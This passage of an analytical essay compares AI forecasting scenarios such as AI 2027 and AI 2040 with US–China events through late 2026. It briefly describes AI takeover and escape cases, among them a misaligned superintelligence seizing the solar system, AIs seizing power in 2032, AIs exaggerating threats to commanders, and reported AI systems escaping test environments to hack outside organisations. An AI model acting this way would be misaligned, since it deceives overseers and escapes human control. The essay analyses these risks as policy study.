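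AGI would come some time after Automated Coder, so these dates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. But Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half in a single quarter, and no government could schedule a treaty around a forecast that changes this fast. The revisions also affect only when Automated Coder arrives, so a forecaster who moves it from 2028 to 2032 may still expect superintelligence a few months after that.

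### One arrival date, two takeoffs

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, later published his own scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story*. He wrote it over three Sundays and says it is very close to his central expectation. In the story, AI fully automates coding at the leading companies in January 2033, and the plot then splits into a fast branch and a slow one.

In the fast branch, an American company's model matches the best human researchers within about a month and soon invents algorithms around a thousand times better at learning from limited data. The company has strong evidence that this model is misaligned, so it spends two months working out how to make the next one love humans. By July it fears that competitors have discovered or stolen the method, and it starts training. It has a superintelligence by the end of the summer. The new AI is fond of people at first, as a child is of toys, but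 it loses interest in them and eventually takes the solar system for its own purposes.

In this branch, the United States and China have no time to confront each other. Chinese spies can pass on the company's code, but China cannot easily repeat a training run that took more than six months, and it cannot quickly steal the weights. The American government knows little about what happens inside the company. Superintelligence arrives more than five years later than in *AI 2027*, but nobody has used the extra years to prepare.

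Late arrival also makes this takeoff faster, because the world has had longer to build chips. The company owns the equivalent of 400 million H100 chips, twice as many as the whole world has at the start of 2029 in *AI 2040*. It uses only 20 million for its own research until AI can do the work, then raises this to 100 million. This fivefold increase would make the intelligence explosion about three times faster, by the AI Futures Project's rule that ten times the compute makes one five times faster.

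In the slow branch, AI improves mainly by learning on the job, so progress depends on how widely a country uses it. This favours China, which has five times as many robots as the United States and is catching up in chips. At a summit in late 2033, the two governments agree to keep humans in control of military AI and to ban some uses of AI in biology and chemistry. Both governments cheat on the agreement, and each knows from its spies that the other is doing so.

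In 2034 China overtakes the West in chip production. The United States expects to lose and steps up its sabotage of Chinese AI companies, which it had previously limited to acts it could hide. China finds out and strikes back through its own spies. It also blockades Taiwan, which cuts the American supply of new chips by 40 per cent. As China nears superintelligence in 2035, the United States attacks data centres inside the country with smuggled drones and robots, but does not stop the training run. China's new AI takes charge of nearly a billion robots and builds air defences that can stop nuclear missiles. The United States threatens to bomb China, sees the defences and surrenders.

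In this scenario, the United States is the declining power that attacks because it is running out of time, a role China has in most of the earlier scenarios. A delay of several years could change which country is losing.

Dean links the two outcomes to the speed of takeoff. The United States starts with more compute, so a fast takeoff favours it but leaves little time to work out how to keep control of the AI. If takeoff is slow, China has time to catch up and researchers have time to solve alignment, so China wins and its AI stays loyal. Dean does not think China is inherently more likely to control its AI.

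The slow branch depends on China mastering, by 2031, the machines that print advanced chips, about four times as fast as the Dutch company ASML did. After talking to experts, Dean came to see this as optimistic for China, with about a 30% chance of happening by then instead of 50%. A reader also doubted the surrender, arguing that missile defences would not stop a nuclear weapon in a shipping container and that a desperate country with slightly weaker AI could still build biological weapons. If so, the two countries would end up in another balance of terror.

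### Slow progress and no progress

Superhuman AI could arrive without causing a sudden military crisis. Rudolf Laine's *A history of the future, 2025-2040* (2025) is an early but slow scenario. In late 2026, many people in Silicon Valley declare that AGI has arrived, and by 2028 Anthropic has AI that is superhuman at coding, mathematics and parts of AI research. But each improvement needs expensive experiments, and in the early 2030s the AI is still only about as good as people at long projects with unclear goals.

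The United States and China compete throughout, first by hacking each other's infrastructure and later by building robots. The Communist Party cares most about stability at home. It puts off the question of Taiwan until the mid-2030s, expecting the world to react less once America no longer needs Taiwanese chips. The two countries come closest to war in 2037, when they launch high-speed weapons at each other's unmanned factories on Mars. AI diplomats divide the solar system while the weapons are still in flight, and the weapons are deliberately steered off target.

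The great powers are at peace in Laine's scenario, but North Korea lets much of its population starve because its rulers no longer need workers, and by 2040 people make almost no important decisions anywhere. The United States has working missile defences by 2034, designed about four years earlier. A Chinese government that saw them coming would have had a strong reason to act before they were ready, a danger Laine passes over. One reader also disputed the scenario's pace, calculating that superintelligence would follow within a year of the stage the scenario reaches in 2027 or 2028.

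*The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, covers a wider range of scenarios, including one in which AGI does not arrive before the story ends.

| Scenario | Who confronts whom | The two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Hackers attack companies and governments, while the US–China trade war drags on | A mild slump in which AI stays useful, or a wave of cybercrime using open models |
| Big AI | Washington and American AI companies put pressure on Europe | Europe builds a competitive company, or American companies suspend their services there |
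| Diplomacy | Governments respond to an escaped AI, then distrust each other | A licensing treaty in 2031, or a pause that both powers begin to unwind that year |
| Arms race | The United States and China clash over AI and Taiwan | A war that spreads to data centres, or a nuclear standoff and a monitored truce |
| Take-off | American and Chinese companies race, and their AIs gradually take over the work of running the world | Abundance under AI management, or a seizure of power by AIs in 2032 |

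In the plateau scenario, relations between Washington and Beijing remain bad, but both stop believing that AI will give either of them a decisive military edge, and the idea of an arms race fades. The two countries keep hacking each other, but this is one rivalry among many. In the arms race scenario, American officials conclude by 2026 that AI will be decisive in war, and Chinese leaders come to see American dominance in AI as a threat to the Party's survival. In July 2028 China proposes a pause in military AI and links it to Taiwan. Washington refuses because it has no way to check compliance, and the invasion or blockade of Taiwan follows a month later.

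CFG chose these scenarios partly for their variety, so the number of peaceful endings doesn't show how likely peace is. The contrast between the plateau and the arms race still supports the view that expectations about AI can drive a crisis even when the underlying rivalry is much the same.

### What ten more years would change

Better Chinese chips would at first lower the risk of war, because Beijing would expect to catch up instead of falling further behind. The risk would rise again if China were about to take the lead. In Dean's slow branch, Chinese output doubles every year while Western output grows by 60 per cent, so the ratio of Chinese to Western output rises by about 25 per cent a year. That should give Washington several years' warning, which it could use to negotiate or to prepare an attack.

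If AGI arrives later, the United States will have had more time to build its own chip factories, so a blockade of Taiwan would hurt it less. It would also have less reason to defend the island, so China might find an invasion more tempting. It is unclear whether this makes a war over Taiwan more likely overall, but such a war would be less likely to become a war over AI. Events in Taiwan could also cause the delay. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, AI is delayed because someone has destroyed TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the best chips. New factories will take more than four years to build, and nobody can train a much larger model until they open. The race continues, with each country trying to build the world's largest chip factory.

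New leaders could help or harm, and there is no reason to expect one more than the other. The new president in *AI 2040* proposes a deal. In the Diplomacy scenario's worse ending, a new president lets a company run a trial of research agents that the pause had held back. Beijing does the same within days, and generals on both sides treat the trial as a sprint. A longer wait also means that any agreement has to survive more changes of government.

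**Other states.** More countries with advanced AI would probably raise the risk, because two rivals have only one relationship to manage and five have ten. In the nuclear standoff ending, Europe asks for its own advanced AI to inspect the other two, and the world divides into three blocs that must check one another. A weak state may also think it is about to lose its last chance to act. A reader of Laine's story asked why North Korea and Iran, with nothing to lose, don't use or seek nuclear weapons before the gap becomes too wide.

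**Information.** Better-informed governments would be less likely to go to war over a mistake, which would help a great deal if AI turned out to be less decisive than they had feared. If it were just as decisive, governments that understood it better would be more tempted to attack, as Chinese leaders were in the attack calculation when they had greater confidence in superintelligence.

**Security and sabotage.** A later arrival would give companies more time to protect their weights and spies more time to get past the protection. In Dean's scenario, American development sites are well guarded by 2033, but the companies also run their models in data centres around the world, and China has already broken into many of those. More data centres would make it harder to stop a project with one attack, but better drones would make each attack easier. The net effect depends on whether defence or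 attack improves faster. An attacker who expects to lose access soon also has a reason to act quickly.

Of the changes a later arrival could bring, inspection equipment would most clearly lower the risk, provided that governments built it. In *AI 2040*, governments choose the delay and use it to build this equipment. A delay caused by technical problems would come with no such plan, and officials who think AGI is far away may see no need to pay for inspectors. In the Diplomacy scenario, the two powers are still unsure in the early 2030s whether someone could remove the monitoring devices from the chips.

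Inspectors would also have to keep up with better algorithms. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, a training run that needs a million chips in 2027 would need only ten in 2037, and no inspector could find a site that small. Algorithms may well improve more slowly, and slow progress in algorithms is one of the likelier reasons for AGI to arrive late. But if a chip shortage or a war over Taiwan causes the delay instead, inspectors could face a much harder search, even with ten more years to prepare.

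## How the dated predictions compare with events

By early December 2026, 20 months of the scenario in *AI 2027* could be compared with events. Most of its technical forecasts for that period had come true or nearly so, though often late. Its main geopolitical forecast for 2026, that China would start merging its AI laboratories, had not come true. Nearly every other step of the confrontation is set in 2027 or later.

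The other texts contain fewer predictions that can be checked yet. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives no dates, *AI 2040* places its agreement in 2029, and the period in which Aschenbrenner expected a national project has only just begun. In June 2024 he also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. Those 24 months have passed, but outsiders can hardly check whether the breakthroughs leaked, because one phone call is enough to pass on such a secret.

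### Behind the story, ahead of most forecasters

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions first, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, it estimated how fast the real world was moving compared with the scenario. OpenAI's valuation roughly illustrates the method. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion that June. OpenAI reached that value in October, so a rise predicted to take two months took about six, a third of the predicted pace.

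The team sorted 15 such predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. The team prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 concern compute, which would otherwise dominate the result. That choice is reasonable, but it lowers the estimate considerably.

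In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Some of the rise may be because it stopped counting the older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025. One of these was that AI's score on a standard set of programming problems would rise from 72 to 85 per cent, but the best actual score by then was only 74.5 per cent.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* mostly expected too much, but Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts. He takes the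 figure of 70 to 90 per cent from the *AI 2027* team, however, so his independent evidence on the scenario is mainly about revenue, which the scenario underestimated.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which forecasters also overestimated AI's performance on the programming problems and underestimated the companies' revenue. The AI Futures Project helped to write the analysis, so it is not fully independent.

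How much AI speeds up AI research matters most to the plot, and it is the hardest of these quantities to measure. In the story, AI makes algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. A randomised trial by the evaluation group METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed programmers down, while Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast at coding. Kokotajlo's own guess in August was a factor of two. Coding is only part of research, and researchers still have to wait for chips, so research as a whole probably speeds up less than coding does. The team has also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, which means the story's starting figure was too high.

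The scenario looks weaker on the length of coding tasks that AI can finish. In 2025 that length grew almost exactly as fast as the team's model required. But by the end of 2026 the model has AI completing tasks of about three working weeks with 80 per cent reliability, while Todd expects about six hours. If Todd is right, the model's figure will be too high by a factor of 20. The measure may understate what AI can do. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI now often completes very large software jobs when the result is easy to check.

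| Technical prediction in *AI 2027* | Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents work like employees but are unreliable | Mid-2025 | Broadly right, and the agents were perhaps slightly more reliable | AI Futures Project |
| AI scores 85% on a set of programming problems | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| AI makes algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | Probably less; Kokotajlo put coding alone at 2 in August | AI Futures Project |
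| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | 2025 | About $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
| The leading company earns $38 billion a year | September 2026 | About $65 billion | Todd |
| The latest public model takes 50 times as much compute to train as GPT-4 | Late 2025 | Probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 | AI Futures Project |

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. The chapters of *AI 2027* set in 2026 are about coding and jobs, and don't include any comparable mathematical result.

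### The laboratories that China did not merge

The AI Futures Project calls its chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. The chapter predicted that Beijing would combine its AI projects and prioritize compute. The project's researchers are not China experts, but they think they would have heard by now if this had happened. They were roughly right that Chinese models would be six months behind, since one index puts the gap at about seven.

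This missed prediction affects later parts of the plot. The American cyberattacks that follow the theft do little damage because China has already isolated 40 per cent of its compute. If China's companies were still running separate, connected data centres, the same attacks might set them back by months. If China's leaders expected that, they might decide not to steal the model.

The theft of model weights in *AI 2027* is not due until February 2027. The scenario assumes that by mid-2026 the leading company can guard against major criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached that level, because neither is yet secure against current AI agents, although the weights may be better protected. Theft might therefore be easier than in the scenario. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes the theft of a closed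 model's complete weights in an AI-led cyberattack among its unresolved forecasts, whereas the thieves in *AI 2027* rely on an insider. A lack of news would prove little about either prediction, since a company that lost its weights would have good reasons to keep quiet.

American laboratories are still private companies, but the government can severely restrict their products without running them, as it did in June 2026 when it banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. In the story, officials add military and intelligence staff to the leading company's security team in February 2027 and start preparing to seize data centres only in August.

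The US tightened its limits on advanced chips just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the story, the US takes a similar step nine months later. But Washington had approved some chip sales to China in May. Because its policy moved in both directions, almost any forecast about export controls would have matched some of the events of 2026.

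In the story, both countries also move forces around Taiwan in February 2027. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They settled nothing about Taiwan, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

| Geopolitical prediction in *AI 2027* | Date | Position in early December 2026 | Source |
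|---|---|---|---|
| China starts to merge its AI laboratories | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | AI Futures Project |
| China steals a leading model's weights | February 2027 | Not yet due | *AI 2027* |
| US military and intelligence staff join the leading laboratory's security team | February 2027 | Not yet due | *AI 2027* |
| Both countries move forces around Taiwan | February 2027 | Not yet due; the dispute is unresolved | ChinaFile |
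| The US tightens chip controls | August 2027 | Tightened in November 2026 after some loosening in May | BigGo Finance |
| China seeks an arms control treaty and gets nowhere | August 2027 | Talks began in 2026, with modest results | CBS News |

### Talks in Washington and Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) suggested that Xi wanted to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. A more hopeful assessment from Fudan University was that the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for US–China talks.

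The two governments held their first AI dialogue around the time of the September summit, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). In Washington, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted them (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). *AI 2027* gives the two governments the same roles, but Chinese overtures lead nowhere in the scenario, whereas in 2026 they produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

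The White House calls the first of these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two sides agreed to use the phrase for AI in general because Trump prefers it, so the name does not mean that either government expects superintelligence. He adds that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

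A channel could carry a warning, but the other government would still have to believe it. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats tell the Chinese that their AI is probably misaligned, and the Chinese suspect a trick. An agreed way to test such a claim would have helped more than a faster channel.

At the November summit in Shenzhen, the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. They also discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. China said more broadly that AI should stay under human control. Neither government has explained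 how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The understanding does concern a danger in the scenarios. In the race ending, commanders on both sides take humans out of the loop in 2028, after their AIs exaggerate the threat. But an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still involved in the decision, and a foreign government could not see whether he had thought about it. Inspectors would find his judgment much harder to check than the number of chips in a data centre.

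The real talks also covered subjects other than AI, whereas the diplomats in *AI 2027* discuss only AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that the September announcements included American coal exports and two pandas for an American zoo. The November talks dealt with tariffs and oil shipments. Real negotiators can trade a concession on AI for one on another subject, which gives them more ways to reach a deal but also means a trade dispute can spoil it.

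### Companies asking for limits

AI 2027 has the trailing American companies call for regulation in July 2027 because they cannot keep up with OpenBrain. By September 2026, leaders of the strongest companies were already asking for someone to slow the race. One reason may be that the real race is closer, which gives each company more to gain from a limit that binds everyone. The scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, while the AI Futures Project found an actual lead of no more than two months. The project also published proposals for pacing American AI development in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September.

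In AI 2027, OpenBrain's outside evaluators get a weaker model a week before its release, and the public learns about Agent-4 only from a leak. In October 2026, by contrast, Anthropic said it had given six people from METR access much like that of its own employees. Evaluators with similar access to OpenBrain might have raised the alarm earlier, if they had been free to publish what they found.

An episode in December has no close counterpart in the main scenarios. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. In a joint statement, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to their findings. The agency was apparently concerned about what the research might expose, whereas officials in *AI 2027* welcome AI's hacking skills as an advantage over China.

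Events have more closely matched the prediction in *AI 2027* that developers would withhold models from the public. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in January 2027. Anthropic began using its Mythos Preview model internally in February 2026, announced it six weeks later and gave only selected partners access.

### Why the score says little about the confrontation

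The accuracy of a scenario's technical forecasts is weak evidence that its political ones will come true. A rival scenario with the same figures for revenue, coding and compute, but in which the United States and China sign a treaty in early 2027, would have received the same technical grade. The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event until the committee votes in October 2027, so nothing that happens before then can show which is the better forecast.

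The team also had different evidence for the two halves of its story. It could extend trends in compute and test scores through 2026, but it had no similar trend for predicting a decision by China's General Secretary. The team says its largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey it chose as a measure showed no rise, although the team thinks people do care more about AI than they did a year earlier. Several plot events depend on that attention, including the subpoenas from Congress and the White House's fear of a public backlash.

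Even if China is only running behind the scenario's schedule, the delay might well change the committee's decision, because politics does not slow down along with research. If everything moved at 75 per cent of the story's pace, counting from April 2025, China would begin merging its laboratories around the end of 2026, the theft would come in September 2027 and the committee would vote in August 2028. That vote would fall three months before a presidential election and perhaps after several more summits.

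China's decision in mid-2026 was the only major step in the confrontation whose predicted date had passed, and that prediction was clearly wrong. One miss is too little to discredit the scenario's later events, but it is some evidence against the view that a government will start to race as soon as the technology seems to justify it. February 2027 will provide a better test, because the scenario places a theft, a cyberattack and a show of force around Taiwan in that month.

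## What a story can show and what it does to its readers

A scenario can be right about its first steps and still be a poor guide to how events end, because each later step adds a chance of error. Some critics also think stories about a race can help start one. Both objections are to the scenario form itself, so they would apply even if every forecast about chips and coding came true.

### Ten likely steps

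If a story has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent, as in the example in the section on *AI 2027*. The chance that events still match the story is 51 per cent after three steps and 33 per cent after five.

If a step remains 80 per cent likely even when an earlier one has failed, the chances are as follows:

| Steps that go differently from the story | Chance |
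|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| One | 27% |
| Two | 30% |
| Three | 20% |
| Four or more | 12% |

The writer should therefore expect to get about two of the ten steps wrong. Any one story that changes two of the steps is less likely than the original, but there are 45 such stories.

Adding details to a story can't make it more likely to come true, but readers easily miss this because details make the story easier to picture. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

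In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that *AI 2027* reminded him of this experiment. He imagined that the plot depended on eight unlikely events, each with a 5 per cent chance, and multiplied the chances to get odds of about one in 26 billion, which he considered much lower than his odds of being hit by an asteroid.

His multiplication is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent, which he made up. Eight steps at 50 per cent each give 0.4 per cent, while eight at 80 per cent give 17 per cent. He treated the steps as independent for simplicity, although some make others more likely. For instance, an AI that can do research would make the next technical advance easier.

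A story is also less likely than its ending, because other events can lead to the same ending. If, in the ten-step example, the ending still followed in half of the cases where exactly one step went differently, its chance would be at least 24 per cent, more than twice that of the story. Marcus has good reason to doubt that events will follow *AI 2027* closely, but we can infer little from his calculation about the risk that people will lose control of AI by some other route.

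The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, concedes part of the objection. Its October 2025 paper, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, warns that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, and that someone who has written a detailed scenario may overestimate its chances too. The paper also admits that a story cannot easily show how sure its writers are of each part. Readers don't want to be told that the United States then nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". The team put its doubts into footnotes and expandable boxes, but many readers evidently missed them. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note to the opening of *AI 2027* saying that it did not know exactly when AGI would arrive.

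### What writing it down reveals

The team argues in its defence that a scenario shows one path among many, and that writing it out exposes gaps that are easy to miss in an abstract argument. Its best example comes from drafting *AI 2040*. The team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best human coders, but noticed that much of the equipment for checking such a pause would not exist by then. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the equipment, and this changed what it wanted governments to do first.

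The AI Futures Project applies the same test to other people's proposals. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, but few describe what the United States would do after winning. If it had AGI a year before China, it might hack Chinese laboratories, sell China access or just enjoy the economic growth, and the following year would be very different in each case. Another common proposal is to make AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In October 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain must either keep using an AI it distrusts or let DeepCent overtake it, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to help it choose. The team accepts that liability might still prevent other harms.

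Publication can also expose gaps in a scenario. In *AI 2040*, hardly anything important happens until the two governments make a deal. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he might regret this. He now thinks serious American regulation would probably come first and would make a deal with China more likely. An official who took the published order of events literally could have used it as a reason to do nothing at home.

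A story can also hide gaps. Marcus complains that *AI 2027* never explains how its engineers get from one model to the next. The new model simply arrives, sometimes in a scene where the President is briefed on it. The scenario's supplements estimate how long each advance would take, but estimating how long an invention will take doesn't explain how it works. Writing a scenario is therefore a better way to find missing steps in a plan, where one government has to respond to another, than in the science, where a writer can cover the difficulty with the word "breakthrough".

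A scenario passes the test for governments if each one has already done everything that serves its interests, given what the others are doing. This catches plans in which a rival fails to cheat for no apparent reason. But a reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that real governments also act out of pride. The reader argued that if Xi Jinping insulted the American president on television, American policy might change a great deal even though neither country's interests had changed. Stories written to pass this test will tend to leave out wars that begin with an insult or a blunder.

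Passing the test is also weak evidence in a plan's favour, because a writer who controls the plot can make almost any plan succeed. The team compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client can reject a builder who has no blueprint, but should not hire a builder just for having one.

Several stories are better than one for comparing policies. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government published in June 2026, combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. It leaves out any new action by the British government so officials can add a policy to each future and see what it changes. Suppose inspections prevent a crisis in three of the five futures, and a national project prevents a crisis in only one of those three. If the two cost the same, inspections are the better choice however likely each future is. If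 the project instead worked only in futures where inspections failed, the choice would depend on the probability of each future, which the stories do not include.

Readers cannot infer the odds of war from a scenario. A set of five scenarios with one war, such as CFG's, does not imply a 20 per cent chance of war. *AI 2027* calls its own task impossible and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war.

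The team also argues that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right. This is true of separate steps, such as the merger of Chinese laboratories that did not happen in 2026, but much less true of a whole story. If a ten-step story had an 11 per cent chance of coming true and did not, its writer may still have judged perfectly how likely each step was.

### Who read the stories

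Far more people have seen *AI 2027* than see most policy papers. Almost a million visited its website in the first few weeks, according to the team's own round-up of reactions. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI and appeared on programmes as different as the New York Times's Hard Fork and Glenn Beck's show. The introduction to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the readership in the millions. These figures measure attention, and many visitors will not have finished a text of about 50 pages, while some who did will have disagreed with it.

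Vice President JD Vance is the best-documented reader in government. Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for a New York Times podcast (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). Vance, a later guest, told Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and he feared that if America paused and China did not, people might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

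Two reactions to this answer probably give *AI 2027* too much credit. Some people took the answer as proof that the story had backfired, because a warning about AI had left the vice president thinking about China. Others were impressed that he had not ruled out a pause. But officials in Washington had worried for years about falling behind China in AI, so Vance did not need the scenario to give him the idea.

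The rest of the interview suggests that the scenario had not convinced Vance that AI would surpass all humans at everything within about three years. He compared AI to the cash machine, which he said had increased the number of bank tellers in the country, and he agreed that he was predicting a relatively slow pace of change. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots.

### The commission and the Manhattan Project

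In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. MeriTalk counted 32 recommendations. The first, as The Washington Times (2024) also reported, was for Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The commission may have got the idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had predicted and recommended a government AGI project five months earlier, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

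The available evidence does not establish this. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues, arguing that China might at any time turn out to be further ahead than expected and that the United States should not wait for its intelligence agencies to report this. In the published interview he mentions the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project, but no scenario or essay. He wanted the government to work through contracts with AI companies. This resembles Aschenbrenner's proposed joint venture, but Washington also buys most large technical projects this way. Shulman and Armstrong had already used the phrase "AI Manhattan Project" in 2011.

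Kuiken may well have read *Situational Awareness*. Many people in Washington had heard of it by then, and Ivanka Trump had shared it online. The commission's 793-page report is little help in tracing the idea, because it mentions AGI only a few times, all in connection with the recommendation. Without a statement from a commissioner or a draft that cites Aschenbrenner, only the order of events connects the essay to the recommendation.

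Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 is firmer evidence of access to Congress. It shows that senators wanted to hear from him, but not that he changed how any of them would vote.

### Talking a race into being

Marcus thinks *AI 2027* speeds up the race it warns against. He argues that a plot about US–China conflict feeds the worst fears of hawks in both countries, who respond by giving more money and power to the companies that are racing. Saffron Huang, a guest on Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, objected to the very aim of predictive accuracy, calling it "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought the *AI 2027* team's emphasis on its credentials would mislead people who had not thought much about AI. Similar warnings about race rhetoric date from 2018.

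Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, repeated the charge in September 2026 after two weeks in China. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* list *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* as scenarios that "hyperstition the race", meaning they help make it real by describing it. Labenz reports that nobody he met in China talked about AI as a race. If so, the American stories had not yet persuaded those people, though two weeks of private meetings are weak evidence of the leadership's views.

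For a story to cause a race, American officials have to read it, believe it and change policy because of it, and Chinese leaders then have to respond to the change. If each of these four steps had an even chance, the chance of all four happening would be about 6 per cent. Vance's interview shows that he read *AI 2027* but casts doubt on whether he believed it, and no official has publicly traced a policy to it. A story could also work more slowly, by making a race seem normal to people who never read it, but this effect would be very hard to detect.

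The danger also differs from text to text. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win, so an official who followed his advice would be racing on purpose. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that its team was not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped the story would not come true. Marcus overstates his case when he writes that the scenario never considers working with China, since even in the ending he criticises, Beijing offers large concessions and the President turns them down. A hawkish reader could still conclude from the scenario that China steals models and that a two-month lead is very valuable.

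If stories can bring about a race, they should be able to bring about an agreement too. Labenz seems to accept this, since he spends part of the episode imagining a deal for the two presidents to sign.

### Calls for a slowdown

*AI 2040* came out in July 2026, and on 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of pacing AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the letter encouraged him, and noted that it had followed *AI 2040*. Supporters of the scenarios can cite this timing as evidence of their influence. But it also emerged in July that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked outside organisations, which gave employees of those companies an obvious reason to sign whether or not they had read a scenario.

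*AI 2027* had more time to have an effect. Its writers had spoken at OpenAI more than a year before the letter, and Axios reported that it had attracted a lot of attention among AI researchers. It probably made some of them more willing to discuss a slowdown, but this is an inference from who read it, and showing how much it mattered would require the signatories' own accounts. There is about as much evidence that the stories strengthened calls for a slowdown as that they strengthened the race, and neither case is strong.

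### Who profits

Marcus also objects that such scenarios are practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors believe AGI is near. Some readers went further and saw the plot as an OpenAI business plan, because in the slowdown ending the government closes OpenBrain's American rivals and sells OpenBrain most of their compute.

Aschenbrenner had money at stake through his investment fund. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit, and its plan would make AI companies publish most of what they now keep from competitors.

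A story can still help companies that its writers oppose. Investors hardly needed *AI 2027* to believe that AGI was near, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted it within five years. The scenario may be more useful to a company that wants to avoid regulation. Its lobbyists can quote the passages that put China two months behind and leave out the ending in which an American company's AI kills nearly everyone.
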